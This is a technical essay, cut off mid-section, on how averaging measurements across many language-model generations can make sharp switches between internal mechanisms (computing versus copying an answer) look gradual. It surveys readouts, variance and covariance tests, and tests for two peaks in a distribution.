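# When averaging makes sharp mechanism switches in language models look gradual

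## What would it mean for a model to switch mechanisms while it writes?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what each part of the network does during these runs and how the parts together produce these probabilities.

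Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that most current methods for tracing a computation explain one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to isolate. But a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network, and the network need not produce every token in the same way. It might calculate a result early on and copy it later. The switch from calculating to copying could happen at one point in the text, or over many sentences with both going on at once. Researchers who pool measurements from many texts can easily confuse these two cases, because abrupt switches at different points look gradual when averaged.

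### Activations and mechanisms

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each position in the text the network keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. With some detail left out,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$. These numbers are the network's hidden activations. The attention module (Attn) brings in information from earlier positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what stands at each position on its own. The plus signs matter: all components write into one running total, so two quite different computations can push towards the same next token in the same run.

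Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this definition to neural networks. In a language model, a mechanism is a set of internal components that together compute an output in a particular way.

Suppose a model is asked "What is 36 + 59?" and told to reason before answering, and it writes five sentences: *The tens make 80. The units make 15. So the sum is 95. As a check, 95 minus 59 is 36. The answer is 95.* The model has to compute 95 the first time it writes it. In the last sentence, it could compute the sum again or copy the 95 from two sentences earlier. We'll call computing the sum mechanism A and copying it mechanism B.

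Researchers have seen something like each of these mechanisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, computed this sum when it answered directly. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and the two pathways combine to give 95. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested reuse by replacing intermediate results in a model's written working. Later results often changed as predicted. In one case, the model gave 59471 instead of 59451 for 8493 × 7. So later steps do use what earlier steps wrote, although in that case the model calculated with the altered value rather than just repeating it.

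### The mechanism share

A generation is one text that a model produces from one prompt. Each generation in a data set is an example, numbered $i$, and a step $t$ is a position in it, counted in tokens or sentences. The mechanism share $s_i(t)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how far mechanism B, rather than mechanism A, determines the output at step $t$ of example $i$. In the running example, a share of 0 means that addition (A) alone determines the output, and a share of 1 means that repetition (B) alone does. Many steps contain no result, so the relevant output is the sum the model would state if it had to give one at that step.

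Suppose a researcher changes the 95 in the third sentence to 85, leaves 36 and 59 alone, and looks at the probabilities for the number in the last sentence. A model that only repeats the earlier number would now give 85, while one that only adds would still give 95. Probabilities of 0.7 for 85 and 0.3 for 95 would suggest a share of roughly 0.7. This estimate is crude because the contradiction in the text may itself change what the network does next, but it shows that the share describes what causes the model's answer in one particular text.

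In a sharp switch, the share goes from near 0 to near 1 within one or a few steps of a single generation. In the five sentences above, the switch might come right after the third. Another generation from the same prompt might first count up from 59 in tens and switch only after the eighth sentence. In a blend, both mechanisms contribute at the same step of a single generation, so the share lies between 0 and 1. The share may stay at 0.4 throughout, or it may climb slowly from 0 to 1, which is what people usually mean by a gradual transition.

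Both definitions depend on choices that the researcher makes. A handover that takes twenty tokens is gradual if the steps are tokens and sharp if they are sentences. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary between mechanisms. The two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found work in the same run, so a researcher who counts them as separate mechanisms will see a blend in the direct answer to 36 + 59, while one who counts both as "addition" will see a share of 0. There isn't always one correct way to draw the boundary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that several different circuits (subsets of a network's components and the connections between them) can account for the same behaviour equally well.

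There is evidence that models blend mechanisms. The same review cites a finding, close to the running example, that several parallel pathways write the answer token at once while a model reasons in writing. Some draw on the text generated so far, and others on the question or on worked examples in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found a comparable overlap when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. A two-step inference through Texas ran alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

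### Two meanings of "mixture"

Across 100 generations of the running example, the mean share of repetition in the fourth sentence could be 0.4 in two ways. Forty generations might repeat while 60 still add, so each has a share of 0 or 1. Or all 100 might rely 40 per cent on repetition and 60 per cent on addition, so each is a blend. The statistical term "mixture model" describes the first case. It assumes that each observation comes from one of several classes, and it does not imply a blend inside any one generation.

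### Four readouts

Researchers can't measure the mechanism share directly, so they use a readout, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The common readouts differ a good deal in how closely they approximate the share.

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when a researcher cuts its reasoning short and makes it answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning text after every sentence, appended a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its confidence in it. This gives one measurement per sentence of a single generation, which is the resolution needed here. They note that the added phrase is a mild intervention, since it pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning, and that the method can miss a shift in probability that leaves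 the top answer unchanged.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use a finer relative of the forced answer. For a yes-or-no question they compute the log-probability $S$ that the model would continue with each answer in a specified wording, and take the difference

$$\delta = S(\text{yes}) - S(\text{no}).$$

A value of 2 means a probability of about 0.88 for "yes" against "no". The number is exact for the chosen wording but may change if the wording does. It tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is right.

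Resampling means cutting a generation at a step and sampling many continuations to see where they end. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses 100 continuations with a given sentence in place and 100 without it, and compares the two distributions of final answers. The model finishes its reasoning in its own way, so no artificial phrase distorts the outcome. The continuations must involve chance, because Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that always takes the most probable token will write the same remainder from any point on its own path. Its constant answer then can't be used to tell when the preference formed. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), reasoning models often regenerate the content of a deleted sentence later, so deleting it once can understate its influence.

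Forced answers and resampling both track the model's preferred answer, not the mechanism that produces it. Suppose the model drops the carry at first and would answer 85 if forced, then includes it and would answer 95. The readout jumps, even though addition produced both numbers and the share stayed at 0. The reverse case is probably more common with easy sums. The model would answer 95 throughout, so both readouts stay flat while the network switches from adding to repeating.

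Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that a model can produce the same text while its attention heads behave differently. They collected natural prompts after which models of the Pythia family fell into a loop, then constructed a second set of prompts that showed the looping phrase twice. The models produced identical loops from both sets. In Pythia-1.4B, one attention head promoted continuing the loop after the natural prompts but breaking it after the constructed ones. After the natural prompts, the contributions of two other heads rose abruptly at the second repetition, although the words stayed the same. Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution by projecting its output onto the vocabulary, which is weaker evidence than switching the head off would be.

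In principle, outputs can give no information about which mechanism produced them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same law at a chosen delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Addition and repetition produce different outputs once the text contains a wrong result, which is why the altered 85 could distinguish them, but they produce the same output on an unaltered generation with a correct result.

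A linear probe looks inside. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the activations, for instance the units digit of the sum. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, could decode the individual digits of a sum almost perfectly from the deeper layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. What a probe measures is whether information is present in a form that a simple classifier can pick up. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows how far this can lie from the mechanism:

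- Information can be present and hard to read. By comparing prompts that differ in one digit, Merin recovered that digit from the activations at the end of the prompt with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models (chance is 0.10). A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, got no further than 0.52 even with some 45,000 training questions.
- A probe for a computed value may really be reading the inputs, because every token that Merin varied left a trace at that same position, even an irrelevant colour word.
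- Information can be readable and unused. When a model had to name the capital of the country in which a given city lies, a probe at the last token identified the unwritten country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on. Replacing the entire activation there changed nothing in the answer.

A probe's training labels matter too. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the stage of answer formation, using labels taken from their forced answers. Such a probe is another readout of the preferred answer, even though its input comes from inside the network.

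In an intervention, researchers replace or remove activations and record how the output changes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a simple version, which inserts a hidden state from a run where the model reasons about a maths problem into a run where it answers the same problem directly, and changes nothing else. Any difference in the answer then comes from the inserted state. Interventions can be quite selective. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), altering the components responsible for the units digit changed that digit of the predicted result but not the tens or hundreds.

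Of the four readouts, interventions come closest to measuring the mechanism share, because they test what the output depends on. But if addition and repetition would each suffice to produce 95, removing either one doesn't change the output, which can be mistaken for evidence that neither was at work. Shifting the preference a little is also much easier than controlling the answer. When Zhang and colleagues pushed activations in a chosen direction, $\delta$ shifted slightly, but the written answers did not reliably flip.

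### What depends on the difference

If the model in the running example switches sharply, each generation has a step where the switch happens, which a researcher can locate and test. Disabling the addition components before that step should ruin the result, and disabling them afterwards should have no effect. Someone reading the model's reasoning could also tell which sentences the result came from.

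Averaging across the switch is misleading in this case. Suppose an analysis of the 100 generations attributes the result in the fourth sentence 60 per cent to addition and 40 per cent to repetition. An engineer who relied on that figure and disabled the repetition components would expect a moderate effect in every generation. Instead, 40 generations would lose the mechanism they were using and 60 would not change. Common research practice carries this risk, because one of the two main lines of work that Barez and colleagues describe looks for a circuit that reproduces a behaviour over a whole data set of queries. The problem is worst for rare mechanisms. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it in a method that ranks a model's weights by how much small changes to them raise its average error, because weights that matter only in specific cases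 barely affect that average.

If the model blended the two mechanisms, the 60 and 40 per cent would fairly describe every generation, and the engineer's expectation would be reasonable. There would be no switch to find, but a procedure that always returns the step with the largest change would still return a step. Tests before and after that step would show the same two mechanisms in slightly different proportions.

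## Why does averaging sharp switches give a smooth curve?

Suppose that 100 generations of the addition example each switch once, abruptly and for good, from adding (mechanism A) to repeating (mechanism B), at a step that differs from text to text. Write $\tau_i$ for the switch time of example $i$. Its mechanism share is 0 before $\tau_i$ and 1 from $\tau_i$ on, so averaging the shares of $n$ examples at step $t$ amounts to counting:

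$$\bar s(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t) = \frac{\text{number of examples with } \tau_i \le t}{n}$$

The average curve at step $t$ is therefore the fraction of generations that have switched by that step, which is the cumulative distribution of the switch times. At each step, the curve rises by the fraction of generations that switch there, so its slope is the density of switch times. The curve looks smooth whenever the switch times are spread smoothly over the text, even if each generation switches abruptly.

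### A straight line with two explanations

Suppose one of the 100 generations switches at step 1, another at step 2, and so on up to step 100. At step 25, the share is 1 in 25 generations and 0 in the other 75, so the average is 0.25. At step $t$, the average is $t/100$, so plotting it against $t$ gives a straight line.

If 100 generations all blend the two mechanisms, each with a repetition share of exactly $t/100$ at step $t$, the average is again $t/100$. At step 25, every generation relies 25 per cent on repetition and 75 per cent on addition. At a given step, the generations vary by different amounts in the two sets, but averaging removes that information.

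Any average curve $m(t)$ that climbs from 0 to 1 without dipping, not just a straight line, can arise in several ways. Every generation may blend and follow $m(t)$ itself, or every generation may switch sharply, with a fraction $m(t)$ of the switches occurring at or before step $t$. Mixtures of the two, such as half the generations blending and half switching, can produce the same curve. Collecting more generations gives a more precise estimate of $m(t)$ but can't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same $m(t)$. For the same reason, a good fit of a smooth function to the average curve is not evidence of a gradual process.

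Researchers can infer sharp switches from a steep average curve, but they can't infer blends from a smooth one. Suppose the average share rises from 0.02 at one step to 0.98 at the next. No generation's share can rise by more than 1, so for the average to rise by 0.96, at least four fifths of the generations must have jumped by 0.8 or more between those same two steps.

### The same problem in studies of learning

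Psychologists ran into this artefact when they averaged learning curves over animals or people. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) trace the concern in *Slow or sudden*, a review of how animals learn tasks for rewards. Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s on studying each animal individually, and Estes returned to the issue in the 1950s.

Estes (1956) worked out which curves keep their form when averaged over individuals with different parameters. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* gives his rule of thumb that each parameter must either stand alone or multiply a quantity that depends only on the independent variable. The curve $y = a + bx + cx^2$ meets this condition, but $y = a + be^{-cx}$ does not, because $c$ is in the exponent with $x$.

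Under this rule, a step from level $a$ to level $a + b$ stays a step after averaging if the generations differ only in $a$ and $b$. Differences in switch time make the average look gradual, because the switch time determines where in the text the jump comes and cannot be written as a coefficient. A straight ramp $a + bt$ keeps its form, so generations that blend along straight lines have a straight average until some of them reach 1.

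The chapter also contains a simulation with 100 learners and 120 trials. Each learner stays at chance, 50 per cent correct, until some trial and then improves by a nearly constant amount per trial. The starting trial varies with a standard deviation of 20, so one learner starts improving almost at once and another only after 80 trials. The average rises from the outset in a smooth curve that matches none of the 100 learners. Averaging can also change which formula seems to fit. The chapter reports that Heathcote and colleagues (2000) analysed people's skill learning individually and preferred an exponential curve to the long-popular power law, whose success they attributed to averaged data.

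*Mathematical concept formation in children* describes an extreme case, in which a learner's theoretical curve is flat up to the last error and then jumps. Pooling data from learners who jump on different trials produces the familiar gradual curve.

Individuals differ in how abruptly they learn, so a researcher has to look at individual learning curves to find out. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) examined the curves of individual pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice in several standard tasks. They concluded that the gradual group curve was an artefact of averaging and that individual animals often went from untrained to well-trained responding in something close to a step. Harris took up their suggestion to fit a flexible family of curves (Weibull functions) to each animal, using rats that were learning to approach a food dispenser. Responding often began late, as expected from the averaging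 argument, but then rose relatively gradually. The data on people are mixed too. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* reports that the group curves in four tasks were smooth and closely followed a power law, but a smooth function best described only 14 to 22 per cent of the participants. The other participants' curves had step changes.

### Transitions that take several tokens

A switch inside a language model may well take a few tokens. Suppose that the share follows the same rising curve $G$ in every generation, shifted to that generation's own switch time, so that $s_i(t) = G(t - \tau_i)$. Here $\tau_i$ marks the centre of the transition. Let $g$ be the slope of $G$ and $p$ the density of switch times. The slope of the average curve is then

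$$\frac{d\bar s}{dt} = \int p(\tau)\, g(t-\tau)\, d\tau .$$

This operation is called a convolution. It places a copy of $g$ at every switch time, scales the copy by how common that switch time is, and adds the copies. If the switch is perfectly sharp, $g$ is a single spike and the result is $p$, as before. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* to describe how a model's average loss falls during training.

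If $G$ only ever rises, and does so from 0 to 1, then $g$ has the form of a probability density. Convolving two densities gives the density of the sum of two independent random quantities, and the variances of independent quantities add:

$$\sigma_{\text{average}}^2 = \sigma_{\tau}^2 + \sigma_{g}^2$$

Here $\sigma_\tau$ is the standard deviation of the switch times and $\sigma_g$ measures the width of a single transition in the same way. With switch times spread by 20 tokens and transitions 2 tokens wide, the average transition is $\sqrt{400 + 4} \approx 20.1$ tokens wide. Perfectly sharp switches would give 20. Other combinations, all in tokens, show how little the width of the average constrains the width of a single transition:

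| Spread of switch times | Width of a single transition | Width of the average transition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 14.2 | 14.2 | 20.1 |
| 0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

A researcher who knew the spread of switch times could subtract it and recover the transition width of 2 tokens, but estimating the spread precisely enough is impractical. If the switch times follow a bell curve with a true spread of 20 tokens, the spread in a sample of 100 generations will typically be off by about 1.4 tokens, while the effect of the transition width is only 0.1. It would take about 20,000 generations to reduce the sampling error to 0.1 tokens.

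The convolution assumes that every transition has the same shape, but the sum of variances doesn't need this assumption. If the widths differ between generations, $\sigma_g^2$ becomes the mean of their squares. The average can therefore also hide a minority of blends. If 90 generations switch sharply and 10 take a slow transition 20 tokens wide, the average transition is 21 tokens wide, compared with 20 if all 100 switched sharply.

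Averaging over neighbouring steps causes a similar problem within one generation. Moore and Kuchibhotla point out that reporting one score per training session hides rapid improvements during the session. Pooling a language model's tokens into blocks can hide a switch in the same way. Suppose a generation switches after the twentieth token of a 50-token block. The share is 0 for 20 tokens and 1 for 30, so the block averages 0.6, which looks just like a blend. So a researcher who plots single generations can still mistake a switch for a gradual transition if they smooth the data first.

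### Generations that never switch or switch back

So far we have assumed that every generation ends up with mechanism B. If a fraction $q$ of generations never switches, the average levels off at $1 - q$, and it is easy to mistake that plateau for a lasting blend of mechanisms within each generation.

Some generations may switch back, for instance when the model stops repeating its result and works the sum out again as a check. If every generation starts with mechanism A, the average at step $t$ is the number of switches to B so far, minus the number of switches back, divided by $n$. Its slope therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates of switching. If 50 of 100 generations are using repetition, and at every step five of these go back to adding while five others start repeating, the average stays at exactly 0.5. This looks like a stable, even blend, although a tenth of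 the generations change mechanism at each step.

### Texts of different lengths

Generations rarely have the same length, so researchers often plot a quantity against the fraction of the text completed. This replaces the switch time $\tau_i$ by $\tau_i / L_i$, where $L_i$ is the length of the text, and the average becomes the cumulative distribution of these relative switch times. Rescaling can blur or sharpen the average curve. If every generation switches at token 50 and the texts run from 100 to 500 tokens, the average is a step when plotted against token position, but the relative switch times range from 0.5 down to 0.1, so the rescaled average is a slope. If every generation instead switches 60 per cent of the way through, the average is a slope when plotted against token position and becomes a step after rescaling. Rescaling also distorts the width of each transition, because one that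 takes 10 tokens fills a tenth of a 100-token text but a hundredth of a 1,000-token text.

Psychologists call rescaled learning curves Vincent curves and have sometimes found them useful. One advantage of rescaling is that every learner, or every text, contributes to every point of the curve. *A fundamental property of all or none models* uses seven experiments with children, adults and rats to test the idea that performance is flat until a learner suddenly learns the task. Most of the tests supported the idea, but some Vincent curves covering only the responses before each learner's last error departed significantly from flatness.

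Without rescaling, short texts drop out of the average as $t$ grows, and this alone can bend the curve. For example, a set of 100 generations might contain 40 that repeat from start to finish, each 100 tokens long, and 60 that add from start to finish, with one of the 60 ending at each step from 41 to 100. The average, here the share of running texts that repeat, rises smoothly even though no generation switches or blends the two. It starts at 0.4, reaches 0.67 after step 80 and ends at 0.98, when one adding text is left beside the 40 repeating ones.

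David (2025) encountered this effect in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David had two 8-billion-parameter models answer 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at fixed points between token 4 and token 512 to predict whether the final answer would be correct. After four tokens, the probes were already right 76 per cent of the time on average. Their average performance declined at later tokens, which could be read as the models becoming less confident in their answers.

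But the sample shrank from 1,500 texts at token 4 to 566 at token 512, and the remaining texts came mostly from hard problems, where the probes did worse throughout. Within each difficulty level, accuracy was nearly constant along the text. David attributes the overall decline to the change in which texts remained.

This explanation is convincing for the broad trend, but the late figures are unreliable because few texts remain by then, and most of those have wrong answers. David also stopped all texts at 512 tokens, so some of the longest may have ended before the model gave an answer. Pooling easy and hard problems affected the early figures as well. At token 4, the probe's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.84 for all problems together, but 0.77 for the easy ones and 0.72 for the hard ones. Part of the pooled score probably comes from distinguishing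 easy problems from hard ones, since Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85 per cent of the easy problems and 32 per cent of the hard ones.

A researcher can avoid the problem by following a fixed set of texts that all reach a given length, but will then learn only about long texts. Splitting the data by difficulty, as David did, helps if difficulty is what distinguishes the short texts from the long ones.

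### Sorting by the final answer

Resampling leads to an artefact of its own. Suppose a model answers 95 in 70 per cent of its generations and gives some other number in the rest. Resampling a text at step $t$ estimates

$$M_t = P(\text{final answer is 95} \mid x_{1:t}),$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to step $t$. Before the first token, $M_0 = 0.7$. At the end of the text, $M_t$ is either 1 or 0.

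What happens to $M_t$ on average when the model writes one more token? The model picks token $v$ with probability $p(v \mid x_{1:t})$, so the expected next value is

$$\sum_v p(v \mid x_{1:t})\, P(\text{final answer is 95} \mid x_{1:t}, v) = M_t .$$

This is the law of total probability. Suppose $M_t$ is 0.7 and only two tokens are possible next. One has probability 0.75 and would raise $M_t$ to 0.9, and the other has probability 0.25 and would lower it to 0.1. The expected next value is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, the same as the current value. A random sequence with this property is called a martingale. The mean of $M_t$ over all sampled texts therefore stays at 0.7 at every step, even though $M_t$ for each text moves from 0.7 to either 1 or 0.

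Sorting the texts by their final answer before averaging replaces the flat line with two sloped ones. Suppose each text stays at 0.7 until a commitment step, which is equally likely to be any step from 1 to 100, and then jumps to 1 with probability 0.7 or to 0 with probability 0.3. At step 50, half of the texts have jumped. Among those that will end in 95, half are at 1 and half at 0.7, so their mean is 0.85. Among the others, half are at 0 and half at 0.7, so their mean is 0.35. Over all steps, the first group's mean rises steadily from 0.7 to 1 and the second's falls steadily to 0. Commitment therefore looks gradual in the plot, although each text jumps only once. Weighting the two means at step 50 by group size gives $0.7 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.35 = 0.7$, the same value as the flat line.

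The climb in the sorted curve has a simple formula. Selecting the texts that end in 95 favours those with a high $M_t$, in proportion to $M_t$ itself, and this gives

$$E[M_t \mid \text{final answer is 95}] = M_0 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(M_t)}{M_0}.$$

The variance of a martingale never decreases, so the sorted curve never falls. The curve depends only on the variance at each step, so a few texts that have jumped all the way can produce the same curve as many that have each moved a little.

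The flat line is a useful check, but the mean stays flat only if the texts and their continuations come from the same distribution, with the same temperature and other settings. The mean can drift if the model always took the most probable token when writing the original text but sampled the continuations. Texts that have ended must stay in the average at their final 0 or 1. The texts must also be unfiltered. If a study keeps only generations with a correct answer, the average probability of a correct answer will rise along the text, because every one of them ends at 1. Using a limited number of continuations per step adds noise to each estimate but doesn't bias the mean.

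This rule doesn't apply to forced answers, because cutting the reasoning short changes what the model would have written. A model might answer 95 in 40 per cent of cases when made to answer immediately and in 70 per cent after its full reasoning. The average then rises without any sorting, because the reasoning helps on average. The mechanism share can also rise on average, since it isn't a forecast of the final answer. In both cases, the rise could still come from abrupt changes at different steps in different texts.

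## What does the spread across examples reveal that the average hides?

At step 50 of the straight-line example, the average share of repetition is 0.5 whether the generations switch sharply or blend, but the standard deviation differs. If they switch sharply, 50 generations have a share of 0 and 50 have a share of 1. Each is 0.5 from the average, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If they all blend in the same proportion, every generation has a share of 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.

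### The largest possible variance

A share $s$ lies between 0 and 1, so $s^2$ is never larger than $s$, and the two are equal only at 0 and 1. If the average share at some step is $m$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = E[s^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m).$$

The variance reaches $m(1-m)$ only if every share is 0 or 1. The shortfall has a simple form:

$$m(1-m) - \operatorname{Var}(s) = E[s(1-s)].$$

For a single generation, $s(1-s)$ is 0 if one mechanism determines the output and 0.25 if both contribute equally. The shortfall therefore directly measures blending within single generations.

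The spread across examples also shows how long transitions take. If the share $s$ climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 over $w$ steps, $s(1-s)$ summed over the whole generation is about $w/6$. That is about 1.7 for a ten-token transition and 0 for a sharp one. The sum doesn't depend on when the switch happens, so estimating the width this way takes far fewer generations than the roughly 20,000 needed to get it from the average curve, provided that the shares are accurate.

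Maximal variance at one step doesn't show that any generation switches, though. If 50 generations add from start to finish and 50 repeat from start to finish, the variance is 0.25 at every step.

### How many answers per step?

In practice, a researcher has to estimate the shares. In the test that changes the written 95 to 85, they could cut each generation at step $t$, sample $k$ answers and record the fraction that are 85. If each answer is 85 with probability $s$, this fraction scatters around $s$ with variance $s(1-s)/k$. Across generations,

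$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{observed}) = \operatorname{Var}(s) + \frac{E[s(1-s)]}{k}.$$

With $k = 5$ and an average of 0.5, sharp switches still give a standard deviation of 0.50. A common blend now gives $\sqrt{0.25/5} \approx 0.22$ instead of 0, so the two remain easy to tell apart. With $k = 1$, the right-hand side becomes $\operatorname{Var}(s) + E[s(1-s)]$, which always equals $m(1-m)$, so the standard deviation is 0.50 in both cases. Adding more examples with one generation each doesn't help.

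In principle, two answers per generation are enough to distinguish a blend of mechanisms from a single one. Two answers sampled at the same point disagree half the time if the blend is even, and never if the generation relies on one mechanism. The answers have to be sampled because a model that always gives its most probable answer would output 85 every time at a share of 0.6, making a blend look like pure repetition.

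Blends also widen the spread if their proportions differ between generations, without any switch. The average share is 0.5 in every row of this table:

| Shares across generations | True standard deviation | Observed, $k = 5$ | Observed, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| A third 0.5, the rest 0 or 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
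| Half 0, half 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An intermediate standard deviation can have several causes. A true value of 0.41 fits the fourth row, but it also fits a set of generations in which half hold a steady blend of 0.09 and half hold one of 0.91, or in which each climbs slowly over 50 steps at a different time. Some of the variation may also come from the prompts, for instance if easy sums involve more repetition than hard ones. A researcher can remove the variation between prompts by generating many texts from each prompt and computing the variance within prompts. The remaining variance may still come from texts that blend in different proportions, even though they share a prompt.

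### Comparing two steps of the same generation

One answer per step is enough if the researcher compares two steps. Call the earlier step $t$ and the later one $u$, and let $F(t)$ be the fraction of generations that have switched by step $t$. With sharp, permanent switches, the product of a generation's two shares is 1 only if it has switched by step $t$, so the mean of the product is $F(t)$. Subtracting the product of the two averages gives the covariance:

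$$\operatorname{Cov}(s(t), s(u)) = F(t) - F(t)F(u) = F(t)\,(1 - F(u)).$$

In a common blend the covariance is 0, because all generations have the same share at each step. Sampling a single answer at each step adds noise, but the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the other, so it doesn't change the covariance on average. For steps 40 and 60 of the straight-line example, 100 generations would give roughly these counts:

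| Answer at step 40, then at step 60 | Sharp switches | Common blend |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, repetition | 40 | 24 |
| Addition, repetition | 20 | 36 |
| Addition, addition | 40 | 24 |
| Repetition, addition | 0 | 16 |

For sharp switches, the covariance is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. With 100 generations of a common blend, its sampling error is about 0.024, so confusing a common blend with sharp switches is unlikely.

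The bottom row can also be used to limit how long a transition lasts. For a rising average curve, the largest possible covariance is $F(t)(1-F(u))$, and the observed covariance is smaller by exactly the frequency of repetition followed by addition. If transitions take ten steps, this sequence occurs when the two steps are close together and disappears once they are ten or more apart. The shortest gap without such pairs is therefore an upper limit on the length of a transition, provided there are enough generations to catch rare pairs.

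Steady blends with different proportions also have a positive covariance, but it doesn't change with the distance between steps. If half the generations stay at 0.3 and half at 0.7, the covariance is 0.04 for any two steps. With sharp switches, the covariance falls from 0.25 at step 50 alone to 0.16 for steps 40 and 60 and 0.04 for steps 20 and 80. Generations that switch back also produce repetition followed by addition, but less often at neighbouring steps than a blend does. On the plateau where five of 100 generations go back to adding at every step, five per cent of neighbouring pairs show this sequence, compared with 25 per cent in an even blend.

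This works only if the researcher discards each sampled answer before the text continues. If the model could read its answer from step 40 when it answers at step 60, it might copy it, and the two answers would then covary even if every example had the same blend.

### Histograms and the dip test

A histogram of the shares at one step shows where the generations lie as well as how widely they scatter. For example, with 100 generations, five sampled answers from each and an average share of 0.5, sharp switches would leave 50 generations with no answers of 85 and 50 with five. If all the generations shared the same blend, roughly 3, 16, 31, 31, 16 and 3 of them would have zero, one, two, three, four and five such answers. A histogram that pools many steps can have two peaks even when the generations never differ, because generations that all follow the same S-shaped blend spend most steps near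 0 or 1. This matters for interpreting the two-peaked histograms of answer confidence that researchers have found in reasoning texts.

Psychologists often take two peaks in a distribution as a sign of two underlying processes. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) notes that several statistical tools can detect two peaks, but none is a clear gold standard. One widely used tool is the dip test, introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985). It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of observations at or below each value. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If there are two peaks, the curve flattens in the gap between them and then steepens again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked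 distribution. The p-value comes from comparing this dip with the dips in random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, which is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell from a two-peaked one.

The test makes no assumption about the shape of the peaks, but it does assume independent, continuous data, and answer counts out of five are not continuous. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the manual of a standard software package, gives an example in which the four values 0, 0, 1 and 1 produce a p-value of 0. Because the package's reference samples contain no ties, the six piles of equal values from a common blend could also be mistaken for several peaks. Probabilities computed from the network are a better input.

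The dip test can easily miss two groups that overlap. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped noise produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In a simulation with 31,000 observations, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found reliable detection from a distance of about 2.4 standard deviations. With 50 observations per group, according to Maechler and Ringach, the test usually finds nothing significant even at a distance of 3. An equivalent case is 100 generations, half of them switched, with a readout that moves from 0 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.33. The test misses such groups partly because its uniform reference distribution makes it conservative, so a non-significant result is weak evidence for a blend. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) recommends no single test but reports that Silverman's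 test, which measures how much smoothing it takes to remove the second peak, has more power in moderate to large samples.

With very large samples, the dip test has the opposite problem. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) point out in *Z-Dip* that it rejects a single peak because of trivial irregularities. They propose subtracting the dip expected by chance and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes samples of different sizes comparable. When there are very many observations, they also propose drawing smaller subsamples.

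Fitting a mixture of bell curves can detect groups that overlap too much to form two peaks. But *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which looks for distinct size classes in animal ornaments, warns that two bell curves will usually fit a single skewed group better than one does. This warning also applies to readouts bounded between 0 and 1, which are often skewed.

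### A point that all mixtures share

There is another way to find overlapping groups, which needs several steps with different averages. Let $f_A(x)$ be the probability density of the readout $x$ among generations that add, and $f_B(x)$ the density among those that repeat. When a fraction $m$ has switched, the density over all generations is

$$g_m(x) = (1-m)\,f_A(x) + m\,f_B(x).$$

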